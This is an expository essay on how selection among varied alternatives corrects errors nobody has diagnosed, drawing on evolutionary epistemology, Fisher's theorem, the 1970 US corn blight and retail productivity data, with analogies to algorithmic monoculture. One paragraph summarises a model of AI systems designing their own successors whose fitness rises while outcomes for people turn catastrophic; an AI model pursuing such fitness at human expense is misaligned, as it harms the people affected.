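# Variation and decentralization as conditions for correcting errors without understanding them

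## How selection corrects errors, and why variants must differ

Selection can improve a group of things without anyone finding out what was wrong with it. Wheat plants that resist a fungus leave more seed than plants that succumb, so after some generations most of the field is resistant, although no plant has changed and nobody has studied the disease. A badly run shop loses its customers to the shop across the road and closes, and neither owner may ever know what drove them away. Both cases involve a set of variants, or alternative ways of doing the same thing, and the better variants gain share from the worse ones over time.

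How well selection corrects errors that nobody has diagnosed depends heavily on how different the variants are, which now matters in practice. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that algorithms are replacing individual human judgement in hiring, lending, medicine and criminal justice. When one algorithm replaces thousands of people who each decided in their own way, the alternatives that selection needs may disappear.

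In *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) distinguish transformational from variational theories, which helps explain how errors can be corrected without being understood. They call theories of human history transformational because these theories hold that a culture changes when the people in it change. Darwin's theory is variational. Individuals differ from the start, and the make-up of the population changes because some types persist while others vanish. The individuals themselves stay the same, so none of them has to learn anything.

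People do learn, though, so it is harder to tell whether selection or understanding produced an improvement in their technology. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, tried to separate the two using a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a sliding weight. Each participant had five attempts at placing the weights to make the wheel roll faster, then passed the last two arrangements and their results to the next person in a chain of five. Afterwards, Derex and colleagues tested participants' understanding by asking them to compare the speeds of the wheels in ten pairs. They had predicted that the wheels would get faster along the chain while scores on this test would not improve, and they concluded that technology can get better without better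 causal reasoning. Letting participants pass on a written theory of the wheel had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Most of the theories covered only one feature of the wheel, and receiving one narrowed the range of arrangements the next person tried.

Later teams were less sure. A group in Lyon repeated part of the experiment and found that technical reasoning mattered. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, then tested 90 people in 18 chains in Gothenburg. In all three experiments, the fourth person came close to the wheel's highest possible speed. In Gothenburg, a chain got there in about 20 attempts, out of 20,736 possible arrangements, which suggests that people started with some sense of where the weights should go. Scores on the ten-pair test were unrelated to wheel speed,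 but the written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues think the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them. They seem right, which weakens the claim that the chains improved without understanding. Still, improvement seems to require little. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, selective copying of successful solutions is enough.

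### Blind variation and selective retention

The American psychologist Donald Campbell published the general account in 1960, and *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (Campbell 1997) reprints its core. He argued that an answer someone could have worked out from what they already knew is not really new, so a real gain in knowledge must come from an attempt that went beyond foresight and was in that sense blind. Successful attempts begin just as blind as failed ones, and only the environment they meet separates them. He concluded that the process needs a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting, and some means of preserving and reproducing the variants that do well. He held that this process underlies every increase in the fit between a system and its surroundings.

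Some errors can be caught without a trial, as when an engineer rejects a bridge design on paper. Campbell argued that such foresight is a short cut. His main example is eyesight, which lets an animal detect a cliff without walking off it. But the eye is itself a product of past selection, and Campbell thought that every short cut also involves trial and error at some level of its own working. On this view, diagnosis is an easier substitute for selection that earlier selection made possible. It presumably works best on problems that resemble the old ones, while other problems still require someone to try things.

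Campbell gave examples and criteria for "blind" variation but no definition, and much later tried the word "unjustified" instead, according to Simonton (2022) in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*. "Blind" never meant random, though Simonton admits to having treated the two as the same in earlier work. Simonton now scores how *sighted* an idea is by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability that the person comes up with it straight away, its usefulness, and how far the person knew of that usefulness beforehand. An idea with an initial probability of 0.1, a usefulness of 0.9 and prior knowledge of 0.5 scores 0.045. So managers and officials can choose carefully and purposefully and still be mostly blind, in this sense, about which of their choices will work.

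Campbell's claim probably goes too far in one respect. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*, points out that a locksmith can push a blank key into a lock and file it where the lock leaves marks, so that the key comes to fit without any competition among keys. Copying a program onto a second computer also gives that computer new abilities all at once. Cziko answers that copying only moves an existing solution, and that trial and error produced the program in the first place.

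### Four conditions

Biologists and philosophers have boiled natural selection down to short lists of requirements. The core of those lists, according to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, is variation, heredity and differences in fitness. Those are enough for a population to change. For it to correct its errors reliably, a slightly different list is more useful:

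1. Variants differ in ways that affect their results.
2. Their failures are not all shared.
3. Results affect which variants spread.
4. Failures leave survivors.

Variants must differ in ways that affect results, so one seed line sold in two brands of sack is still one variant. Even variants that differ greatly can share a weakness, and when that weakness matters, selection has no better variant to favour. A uniform crop, such as the corn many American farmers were growing in 1970, is the extreme case.

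A variant's success is evidence of its quality only to the extent that quality makes variants succeed. Campbell came to doubt this link even in science. He noticed that the model of variation, selection and reproduction applied just as well to the Appalachian churches that his relatives attended, and that languages split and spread in the same way without becoming suited to their countries. Romanian, he wrote, would serve Portugal as well as Portuguese does, given a dozen or so extra words for gathering cork. Scientific beliefs, too, spread partly for reasons of publication and teaching that have little to do with whether they are true.

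Trial and error also requires that someone survive each error to make the next trial, so a good average outcome does not protect against a single loss that ends the process. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which successors get computing power. In this model, fitness can settle at the highest reachable value and the outcome for people can still be catastrophic if fitness and human benefit are only loosely related and nothing limits how bad an outcome can get.

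### What variation is worth

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher worked out in 1930 how fast selection can raise fitness. Call a variant's fitness the number of copies it leaves in the next round for each copy there is now. In the simplest form of Fisher's result, which Harris derives, one round of selection changes the mean fitness of the population by:

gain in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

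Suppose two variants have fitness 1.0 and 1.2, and each makes up half the population. The mean fitness is 1.10, and each variant lies 0.1 from it, so the variance is 0.01. Selection raises the mean by the variance divided by the mean, 0.01/1.10 or about 0.009, to about 1.109. Counting copies gives the same answer, because the fitter variant's share rises from 50% to about 54.5%. With only one variant, the variance is zero and so is the gain, however good or bad that variant is.

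The variance in fitness is proportional to the square of the gap between the two variants. Shrinking the gap from 0.2 to 0.02 reduces the variance a hundredfold, so selection between nearly identical variants corrects almost nothing. Selection also uses up the variation it depends on. Once the better variant makes up 99% of the population, the next gain in mean fitness is only about 0.0003. The mean can never exceed 1.2, the fitness of the best variant present at the start.

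This holds only if variants copy themselves faithfully. Harris's full equation has a second term for changes during copying. Suppose one in ten of the better variant's copies comes out as the worse variant. Selection still adds 0.009, but the faulty copies subtract about 0.011, and the mean falls from 1.10 to 1.098. A less fit variant can win in the long run if its imperfect copies do tolerably well and its rival's do badly. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. AI systems that design their successors are far from copying themselves faithfully, and in Harris's model their fitness need not rise without further assumptions.

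The formula also holds the environment constant. Fisher split the total change in fitness into a part due to selection, measured against the original environment, and a part due to changes in the environment itself. The environmental part is often negative, as Frank (2011) explains in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, and the total is usually close to zero. For example, a pest that adapts as fast as a crop can cancel the crop's whole gain from selection. According to Frank (2015), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, Fisher's meaning was not recognized until the later work of George Price. Variance in fitness therefore measures how much selection contributes, not whether fitness is increasing overall.

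### Why the number of variants misleads

The number of variants is a poor measure of protection when their errors are correlated, meaning that the errors fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would.

Suppose n forecasters estimate the same quantity, their errors all have the same variance, and the errors of any two have correlation r. Averaging the forecasts reduces the variance of the error, but only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of what a single forecaster would have. A smaller group with fully independent errors would do equally well. The size of that group is the effective number of variants:

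effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 50 variants with a correlation of r = 0.3, the effective number is 50/15.7, or about 3.2. Adding more variants of the same kind adds almost nothing, since the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

| Correlation between errors | 10 variants | 50 variants | 1,000 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
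| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

When the correlation between variants is 0.3, increasing their number from 10 to 1,000 adds less than one effective variant. Keeping 10 variants and lowering the correlation to 0.1 adds more than two.

Hedden and Raghavan call independent errors implausible for both human and algorithmic deciders, because people share a culture and its biases, while algorithms tend to be trained on overlapping data and to use the same résumés and LinkedIn profiles. The more the errors overlap, the less it helps to have many deciders.

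The effective number describes what happens on average, and it can understate the risk that all the variants fail together. If ten variants each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion trials. But if they share a component, such as a supplier or a piece of software, that brings down all ten 5% of the time, they fail together at least 5% of the time. Improving the rest of each design or adding more variants with the same component cannot bring the rate below 5%.

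Testing the variants one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each can still fail 10% of the time, with about half of those failures coming from the shared component and half from its own faults. If those other faults are independent, the correlation between any two variants is about 0.47 and the effective number is 1.9. Two independent variants would fail together 1% of the time, whereas these ten do so 5% of the time. Judging the risk of rare joint failures therefore requires knowing what the variants have in common, and a correlation coefficient is only a rough guide to that.

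### Variation without decentralization, and the reverse

Decentralization means spreading decisions over many parties who can each choose differently. It often produces variation, which may be why people tend to conflate the two, but either can exist without the other.

Hiring managers at different firms can make the same errors even though nobody coordinates them. They tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate candidates with a non-native accent, according to earlier research cited by Hedden and Raghavan. An applicant with an accent can therefore be underrated at one firm after another.

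Google alone decides which results its search engine shows, but it deliberately includes some that it rates as lower in quality to find out whether its ratings are wrong. Netflix and LinkedIn run similar experiments. This is called exploration, which means trying options of uncertain value and accepting some immediate loss in order to learn about them.

Decentralization still matters. Google runs its experiments only because it considers them worthwhile, and a single decision could end them. They also cover only the options that someone at Google thought of testing. Separate groups don't need anyone's permission to differ, and can explore by making different choices. But a central operator can collect failures from everything it runs and send out one correction, as operators of driverless car fleets do, and scattered owners would struggle to match that. Which arrangement corrects errors better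 is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect the same answer everywhere.

### Variants in use, in reserve and not yet made

A variant in use can replace a failing one with nobody in charge, because it is already producing results and customers or farmers can switch to it. A variant in reserve, such as old seed in a cold store or last year's version of a program, produces no results until someone takes it out. That person has to notice the failure, guess enough about its cause to pick a replacement without the same fault, and then wait while the replacement multiplies. A reserve is much better than nothing, but using it requires some of the diagnosis that selection among working variants makes unnecessary.

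Existing variants can also run out. Cziko compares choosing among them to standing at a locked door with ten keys, none of which may fit. Creating new variants is far more powerful, especially when people or nature can take the best of one generation, vary it, and select again. How long that takes depends on how much each attempt reveals. A thief guessing a four-digit PIN learns from a wrong guess only not to repeat it, and may need all 10,000 guesses, while a farmer adjusting the amount of fertilizer learns from each harvest whether to use more or less.

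Small adjustments can fail when a problem has more than one peak. Cziko gives the example of a drug for high blood pressure that helps somewhat at a low dose, does little at a middling dose and works best at a high one. A doctor who starts low and makes small adjustments will see each increase do worse than the last, and will settle on the low dose. Cziko suggests starting with widely scattered variants, so that some begin near the higher peak. If everyone has already converged on the low dose, only a large change made without knowing whether it will help will get them off it.

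These distinctions matter for foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and reused in many products and decisions. If a thousand firms build on one model, their mistakes may have a common source, even though the firms are free to choose and compete and decentralization seems intact. The people who used to make the same decisions differently may have moved on to other work, leaving no other variant in use and perhaps none in reserve. But those people were never independent of one another either, and whoever runs the model can run deliberate trials on a larger scale than they could. Does handing decisions to a few models or operators leave too few effective variants for selection to reduce errors without anyone understanding them, or does it replace one set of shared errors with another that somebody can find and fix sooner?

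## The 1970 corn blight in the United States

In 1970 southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that American growers had considered minor, spread from Florida to Ontario in about six months and destroyed roughly 15% of the United States corn crop. It became an epidemic because most American corn plants, although they came from many companies and breeding lines, had inherited the same small piece of genetic material, which made them all vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. The epidemic was over by 1972.

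### Cheaper hybrid seed

A corn plant has male flowers in the tassel at its top and female flowers in the ears lower down, so it can pollinate itself as well as its neighbours. Breeders make hybrid seed by crossing two inbred lines. The resulting plants often do much better than either parent, but their offspring do not, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. Farmers were planting hybrids in nearly all of the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, by the end of the 1930s, and in the whole country by 1960 (Curry 2022, *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography*). Corn yields more than doubled in that time, and better hybrids account for about half of the increase.

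To make hybrid corn seed, a company crosses two lines and has to stop the female parent from pollinating itself. Workers used to do this by detasselling, walking the rows and pulling off every tassel by hand. Then breeders found a Texas variety that produced no working pollen, so its tassels could stay on. This kind of sterility comes from the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, and passes only from mother to offspring. Certain genes in the nucleus restore fertility, as the Schnable Lab explains in *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility*. A company could therefore use sterile plants as the female parent, put restorer genes in the male parent, and sell farmers seed that grew into plants with normal pollen.

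Several kinds of sterile cytoplasm were available. Shike writes in *When the Corn Died* that companies preferred the Texas kind, or T cytoplasm, because it stayed sterile in hot weather. They used it widely from the early 1960s. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90% of the 1970 crop had it.

Each company had good reason to choose T cytoplasm. Its only advantage was that it made seed cheaper to produce, but it had no known disadvantage until the new strain arrived. A company that kept detasselling paid for the labour every summer without offering its customers any apparent benefit. Competition therefore favoured the cheaper method, as it should, and removed nearly all the variation in cytoplasm without anyone coordinating the change.

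Farmers could hardly have noticed how alike their seed was. Curry reports that the Canadian activist Pat Mooney complained in 1979 that the many brand names had disguised the similarity. The same complaint might apply to vendors whose products run on similar language models. The nuclear genes also varied less than the catalogues suggested. In 1969, hybrids made from six inbred lines covered 71% of the country's corn land, according to the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993). But even two companies with entirely different inbred lines usually had the same cytoplasm, which better inbred lines could not make any safer.

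### One gene with two effects

T cytoplasm causes sterility through a gene in the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. The gene, T-urf13, arose when pieces of DNA happened to recombine. Condon, Leng and colleagues (2013), in *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*, describe it as a patchwork of two mitochondrial genes and one chloroplast gene. About 88% of it comes from DNA that normally codes for no protein, according to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*. The gene produces a small protein, URF13, that sits in the inner membrane of the mitochondrion.

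The older strain of the fungus, race O, did little harm to American corn. Race T has about 1.2 million more letters of DNA, including the genes for a poison, T-toxin. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The fungus lands on a leaf and releases T-toxin.
2. The toxin binds to URF13 in the plant's mitochondria.
3. URF13 forms pores in the inner membrane.
4. The membrane loses the electrical charge that the cell uses to make energy, and the cell dies.
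5. The fungus feeds on the dead tissue and produces more spores.

A plant with normal cytoplasm has no URF13, so the toxin has nothing to bind to. *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility*, a recent paper on sterility in rapeseed, describes the third and fourth steps.

The same protein, URF13, also ruins the pollen. Mitochondria break down in the layer of cells that nourishes developing pollen, but four decades after the epidemic biologists had still not worked out exactly how URF13 causes this. Mutant plants helped to show that one gene was responsible for both the sterility and the sensitivity to the toxin, so breeders could not simply keep the useful sterility and remove the sensitivity. *A five-base-pair insertion is associated with mutation to male fertility* reports that one mutant, which had regained its fertility and lost its sensitivity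 together, had a tiny change in its mitochondrial DNA.

Another fungus, which causes yellow leaf blight, also exploited URF13. The disease turned up in Ohio in 1965 and soon afterwards in most corn-growing states. The fungus's toxin is also harmful only to T-cytoplasm corn, according to JGI MycoCosm, a database of fungal genomes. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, found the genes for race T's toxin, T-toxin, in ancestral species and suggest that they are ancient. If so, the ability to make T-toxin probably existed long before T-cytoplasm corn did, and selection favored a rare strain that had it once there were millions of acres of susceptible plants.

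### Warnings

The first warning came from two plant breeders in the Philippines. They saw the blight severely damage hybrids with American T cytoplasm as early as 1957 and published reports in 1962 and 1965, according to *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 2001), a reposted chapter from a 1985 book. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the new strain in the Philippines to 1961.

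American scientists looked into it. Donald Duvick of Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest hybrid corn company, thought the Philippine environment had aggravated a slight loss of vigour. In 1963 Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, tested the same inbred lines in both kinds of cytoplasm. The lines did equally well in both, and he did not publish the result. The comparison was sensible, but Hooker's team had not used race T, so they could only find susceptibility to the strains they had.

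Yellow leaf blight was a better warning. In UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), the pathologist Gayle Worf recalls seeing badly blighted female rows next to nearly healthy male rows in Wisconsin seed fields in 1968. Worf and a colleague, Deane Arny, then planted inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm. The plants with T cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant. That autumn Worf described this to a meeting of seed producers and suggested returning to normal cytoplasm for seed meant for vulnerable sites. The chief distributor of inbred seed to the trade berated him in front of the meeting.

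At least one company, Funk Brothers of Illinois, noticed in 1968 that popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and mild blights, and went back to an older kind of hybrid.

Race T reached scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa in 1969. Hooker noticed it in the autumn, when the next year's seed was already in storage. In the spring of 1970 he wrote that American hybrids came from many inbred lines but had essentially uniform cytoplasm, so most of the crop was exposed to a fungus that could cause an epidemic. His paper appeared in August, after the epidemic had begun.

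By late 1968 the companies had good evidence that T cytoplasm could make corn susceptible to a disease, but not that this particular epidemic was coming. Seed takes a season to grow, so a warning after the 1969 harvest came too late for the 1970 crop, and Hooker later defended the companies on this ground. Worf's warning came a year earlier, but it concerned a different disease, and he had asked for only a partial change. Iowa farmers sued some sixty companies, alleging that they had known of the weakness before 1969 and perhaps since 1962. The state's supreme court dismissed the class action as improperly brought, and some farmers later won settlements of court costs in individual suits.

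### The spread north and the losses

Doyle traces the disease from southern Florida in February 1970 to southern Alabama and Mississippi in May. By 18 June it covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi, and had reached coastal Texas. The fungus could produce a new generation every ten days, and moist winds carried its spores north into Kentucky, Missouri and the Corn Belt. By late August it was in Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario, though drought held it back in the western Corn Belt.

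Officials were slow to see how bad the blight was. On 1 August the Department of Agriculture still expected a record harvest. When news of the blight's severity reached the Chicago Board of Trade later that month, traders exchanged 193 million bushels of corn in a day, breaking a record that had stood for 122 years.

Bauer compares the harvest with the official forecasts:

| | Forecast | Later estimate | Shortfall |
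|---|---|---|---|
| Total crop | 4.8 billion bushels | about 4.1 billion bushels | 14.6% |
| Yield per acre | 83.1 bushels | 71.7 bushels | 13.7% |

Bauer rounds the loss to 15%. These figures measure how far the harvest fell short of expectations, which is not exactly the damage from blight. Drought also reduced the harvest in some areas, which makes the blight look worse than it was. But Hooker pointed out in 1972 that good weather gave northern states better yields than usual, which hid part of the damage.

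Later estimates are close to Bauer's. Bruns gives a loss of 15%, worth $1.0 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) gives about 16%, or $8 billion in today's money. The difference between 15% and 16% means little, because drought and good weather affected the harvest in opposite ways. Shike reports a higher loss of 25%. Doyle gives 1.02 billion bushels, about 21% of the forecast crop, which is inconsistent with Doyle's own figure of 15%.

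The damage was also uneven, which the national average doesn't show. Some southern states lost more than half their corn, and some fields lost almost all of it. Yet when a commenter quoted in *Blight is right*, a post on the crop-diversity blog agro.biodiver.se, showed an audience about 70 years of national yield figures without dates, nobody could tell which year was 1970. With the long upward trend removed, 1970 is visibly bad, but the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 did more harm.

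The country could absorb the loss because it had surplus corn from earlier years and other grains to feed livestock. Food prices rose only slightly. The biologist Garrison Wilkes said the same failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn. Selection requires survivors, and in 1970 stored grain did as much to ensure there were some as anything in the fields.

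### Why it lasted one season

The remedy was to grow corn with normal cytoplasm again, and companies still had plenty of breeding stock for it. A sterile line cannot pollinate itself, so breeders maintain it by pollinating it with an otherwise identical line that has normal cytoplasm. The technology that made the crop uniform therefore also required companies to maintain the alternative, though not in the quantities that farmers needed.

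Some normal-cytoplasm corn was also already in farmers' fields. Terry Williams, a young scientist at Pioneer, had given his father enough seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana with a new hybrid that Pioneer had not yet put into T cytoplasm. The crop stood out so clearly that farmers drove from all over to see it and ask his father what he had done differently.

Over the winter, companies grew extra seed in places such as Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. Doyle says there was enough new resistant seed for about 23% of the 1971 crop, while Shike says resistant and partly resistant seed together was enough for about half. Companies sent much of the resistant seed south as a buffer, sold blends of resistant and susceptible seed in the Midwest, and sold susceptible seed in states that had escaped the worst of the blight. Farmers received new hybrids that had not gone through the usual lengthy testing.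 A black market developed, and thieves hijacked a truckload of resistant seed.

A large part of the 1971 crop was still susceptible, and the fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier than in 1970. Yields that year were nevertheless the highest on record. Bauer considers the weather the most important reason. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant 10 days to two weeks early, and cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August slowed the fungus. In late August, about 55% of the Corn Belt acreage had slight or mild infections, but only about 5% was severely infected. By 1972 companies had enough resistant seed for everyone, and they had gone back to detasselling.

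### How much people had to understand

Blind selection would probably have corrected the mistake eventually, but slowly. A farmer who lost a crop and switched to another brand at random would have had at least an 85% chance of getting T cytoplasm again. If normal-cytoplasm corn had started with one eighth of the crop, yielded twice as much as the rest, and gained share only in proportion to its yield, it would have reached 22% after one season, 36% after two and 53% after three. Farmers who copied successful neighbours would have switched faster, as long as someone had the seed to sell them.

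The recovery was faster because pathologists knew which part of the plant was at fault. They had learned this by comparing plants that differed only in their cytoplasm, and the same experiments pointed to the remedy. They did not need to know about URF13 or how the toxin kills a cell, which took decades more to work out. They needed more understanding than selection alone requires, but much less than an engineer would want before redesigning a machine.

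The comparison also depended on variation. If every line had existed only in T cytoplasm, Worf and Hooker would have had nothing to compare it with, and the companies would have had no other cytoplasm to return to.

The diagnosis did not spread everywhere at once. South African breeders withdrew T cytoplasm only after their own outbreak in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens in Africa*. Selection in the fungus has since reversed, and race O is again the main strain worldwide, according to a study of the fungus in China, *Temporal Change, Frequency, and Spatial Distribution of Mating Types of Bipolaris maydis*.

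### Dangerous uniformity or bad luck?

In *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, blamed uniformity for the blight. In a passage that Doyle quotes, the committee wrote that America's corn plants had become "as alike as identical twins", and that whatever made one susceptible made them all susceptible. It found most other major crops similarly uniform and vulnerable, and attributed this to powerful economic and legislative forces, such as food companies' preference for one kind of crop.

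Balint-Kurti and Pataky think the textbook version of this story is unfair to the breeders. They regard the epidemic as an unusual and unlucky consequence of an advance meant to make seed production more efficient, and its quick end as a success for public research. They have a point about the original decision, because resistance to almost every other crop disease known at the time depended on genes in the nucleus, so breeders had little reason to worry about cytoplasm. No comparable epidemic has struck American corn since.

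Bad luck of this kind had a precedent in oats. In the 1940s, breeders introduced oats with a gene from the Victoria variety that protected them against crown rust. These oats soon covered 98% of Iowa's 5.3 million acres of oats, as Browning (1974) recounts in *Diversity*. Then a new disease, Victoria blight, struck them. The fungus that caused it is closely related to the corn blight fungus, and the gene it exploited was probably the same one that protected the oats against rust. Farmers switched to another family of oats that happened to be ready. Victoria types made up 86% of Iowa's oats in 1947, and the replacements made up 95% in 1948. The replacements were nearly as uniform, and new strains of rust soon overcame them. Browning thought that corn breeders could have avoided the 1970 epidemic if they had learned from oats.

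Whether T cytoplasm was worth the risk also depends on how much money it saved. In 1969 American farmers grew about 66 million acres of corn, and seed cost $13.70 a bushel. If a bushel plants about four acres, the country's seed cost roughly $230 million a year. The epidemic cost about $1 billion, more than four years' worth of seed. For ten years of savings to cover that loss, detasselling would have had to add more than 40% to the price of seed. This rough estimate, which nobody could have made beforehand, suggests that T cytoplasm may not have paid for itself. The savings in labour also went to seed companies, while farmers lost their crops. Funk Brothers, which had switched back early, raised the price of its new hybrid by 17% in October 1970, so the market did reward it for being different, but only after the epidemic.

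In 1993 the National Research Council concluded that genetic uniformity does not in itself cause epidemics, but uniformity in a trait that makes plants susceptible can. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, and yet a fungus virtually wiped them out because they all lacked resistance to it. Corn in 1970 had some diversity in its nuclear genes and almost none in the gene that made it susceptible to race T. It was bad luck that this gene turned out to be dangerous, but putting it into nearly the whole crop meant that any harm it caused would be national.

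Measuring uniformity can also help predict where an epidemic will strike. After the 1972 report, one of its contributors used 36 traits to measure how similar the bean varieties in each state were, and combined this with the area each variety covered. By this measure, pinto beans were the most vulnerable class, and Colorado and Wyoming were at greatest risk. A rust epidemic hit both states in 1981 and 1982 and destroyed 25 to 50% of the region's pinto crop. Most farmers had kept growing the susceptible varieties until the epidemic arrived.

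### Seed in reserve

Corn became somewhat more varied after 1970. The share of corn land planted with hybrids from the six most popular inbred lines fell from 71% in 1969 to 43% in 1980. In a 1981 survey by Duvick, only 5% of corn breeders called genetic vulnerability a serious problem. Duvick found that they relied on replacing varieties often, watching for early signs of trouble, keeping many advanced lines in reserve, and quickly bringing in material from elsewhere. But the number of varieties was again a poor measure of diversity. A comparison of 138 commercial hybrids sold in 1986 with those of 1981 found no increase in genetic diversity, and less than 1% of American hybrid corn had any ancestry from outside North America.

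Smith, Bubeck and Jones (2007), three Pioneer breeders, wrote in *Crop Genetic Vulnerability 35 Years after T-Cytoplasm* that effective breeding inevitably narrows diversity unless someone acts against it. Other crops have relied on a single source of sterility, as corn did. In 1993 the National Research Council found that sunflower hybrids throughout the world used a single source, and warned that Chinese hybrid rice, then grown on 15 million hectares, also depended on just one.

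Seed banks offer a much larger reserve. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which opened in 2008, now holds more than 1.3 million samples as backups for other collections. Such samples protect against the permanent loss of a gene, but they would have been little help in the summer of 1970. Many are old or wild types that yield poorly, and breeders must cross them repeatedly with modern lines before farmers can use them. Records are often so poor that breeders have to screen large numbers of samples more or less blindly.

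Using such a reserve can take years of work and extensive diagnosis, as it did with pinto beans. From 1983, government scientists identified 70 strains of bean rust and tested 1,118 samples from the national collection for resistance to the disease. Breeders eventually released two lines that resisted 33 of the strains. The oat growers of 1948, by contrast, had seed ready to plant. Poorer countries often have neither the breeding programmes nor the seed companies to switch varieties, and the National Research Council doubted that they could react to an epidemic as fast as American corn breeders had.

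Growing different varieties together slows a disease before anyone has to replace a variety. Browning and colleagues in Iowa mixed oat lines that were nearly identical except for their rust-resistance genes. Susceptible plants had much less rust in the mixture than in a field of their own. By 1974 farmers had been growing such mixtures successfully for several years, on more than half a million acres a year. The method suits some crops better than others because mixed varieties can cause problems for processors, as they do with wheat.

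## Firm entry and exit in American retail trade

Pathologists diagnosed what was wrong with the 1970 corn crop, which sped up the recovery. Most failing shops close without anyone investigating why, so American retailing gives a good idea of how much selection can do without diagnosis. Every five years the Census Bureau collects sales and staff numbers from nearly every shop in the country. Economists have used these records to work out how much of the industry's improvement came from shops getting better and how much came from better shops replacing worse ones.

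### Markets without foresight

The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that markets can select good practice even if no firm knows why it works. He objected to economists' usual assumption that firms maximise profits, because when the future is uncertain, every choice has a range of possible results, and "maximise profits" doesn't tell a manager which to choose. A firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever the reason, and for that it only has to do better than its actual rivals.

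Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on it are still moving, and an onlooker might mistake them for good planners. If the petrol moves to another road, travellers stranded there can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed route. This works only if some travellers started on the right road, and if they had all followed the same guidebook, they might all have run out of petrol. Alchian says the group has to be varied and willing to take risks.

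The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Every manager in a survey might say that higher wages did not change how many people the firm employs. Firms that already used less labour would still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the industry as a whole would end up using less labour.

Alchian thought that real managers copy firms that look successful, rather than choosing at random, and that they often copy badly. Some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements, which others then copy. In this account, imitation corresponds to heredity and faulty imitation to mutation.

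A firm can also survive by pure luck. Alchian borrows an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Nobody can tell whether a century-old firm owes its age to chance without knowing how many firms started out with it.

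In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture, the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek (2002) treated competition as a way of finding out which goods people want and who can supply them most cheaply. Competition is useful because nobody knows these things in advance, just as people hold races because they do not already know who will win. Hayek thought much of this knowledge is a knack for spotting local opportunities, which people could not write down for a planner even if they wanted to. Hayek's competitors are therefore less ignorant than Alchian's travellers, since each knows something useful, though none knows enough to predict the result.

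Hayek also thought that nobody can measure how well competition works in the cases that matter, because nobody has a list of the facts it should have discovered. Economists can only compare societies that use competition with societies that do not. He also distrusted averages, because they hide what individual firms are doing. Records of individual shops partly solve this problem. They cannot show the better shops that nobody thought of opening, but they show whether better shops replaced worse ones.

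### Splitting productivity growth into parts

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2002), in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, measured a shop's labour productivity as its sales per hour worked, after removing inflation. An industry's productivity is the average over its shops, and a shop with a larger share of the industry's working hours counts for more. They split the change in this average into five parts:

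| Part | Which shops | What to add up |
|---|---|---|
| Within | Surviving | starting share × change in productivity |
| Between | Surviving | change in share × (starting productivity − starting industry average) |
| Cross | Surviving | change in share × change in productivity |
| Entry | New | final share × (final productivity − starting industry average) |
| Exit | Closed | starting share × (starting industry average − starting productivity) |

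Suppose an industry has two shops with equal shares and productivities of 100 and 60, so the average is 80. The weaker shop closes, and a new one with a productivity of 110 takes its share. The average rises to 105. Entry contributes half of 110 − 80, or 15 points, and exit contributes half of 80 − 60, or 10 points. The surviving shop contributes nothing, because neither its productivity nor its share has changed.

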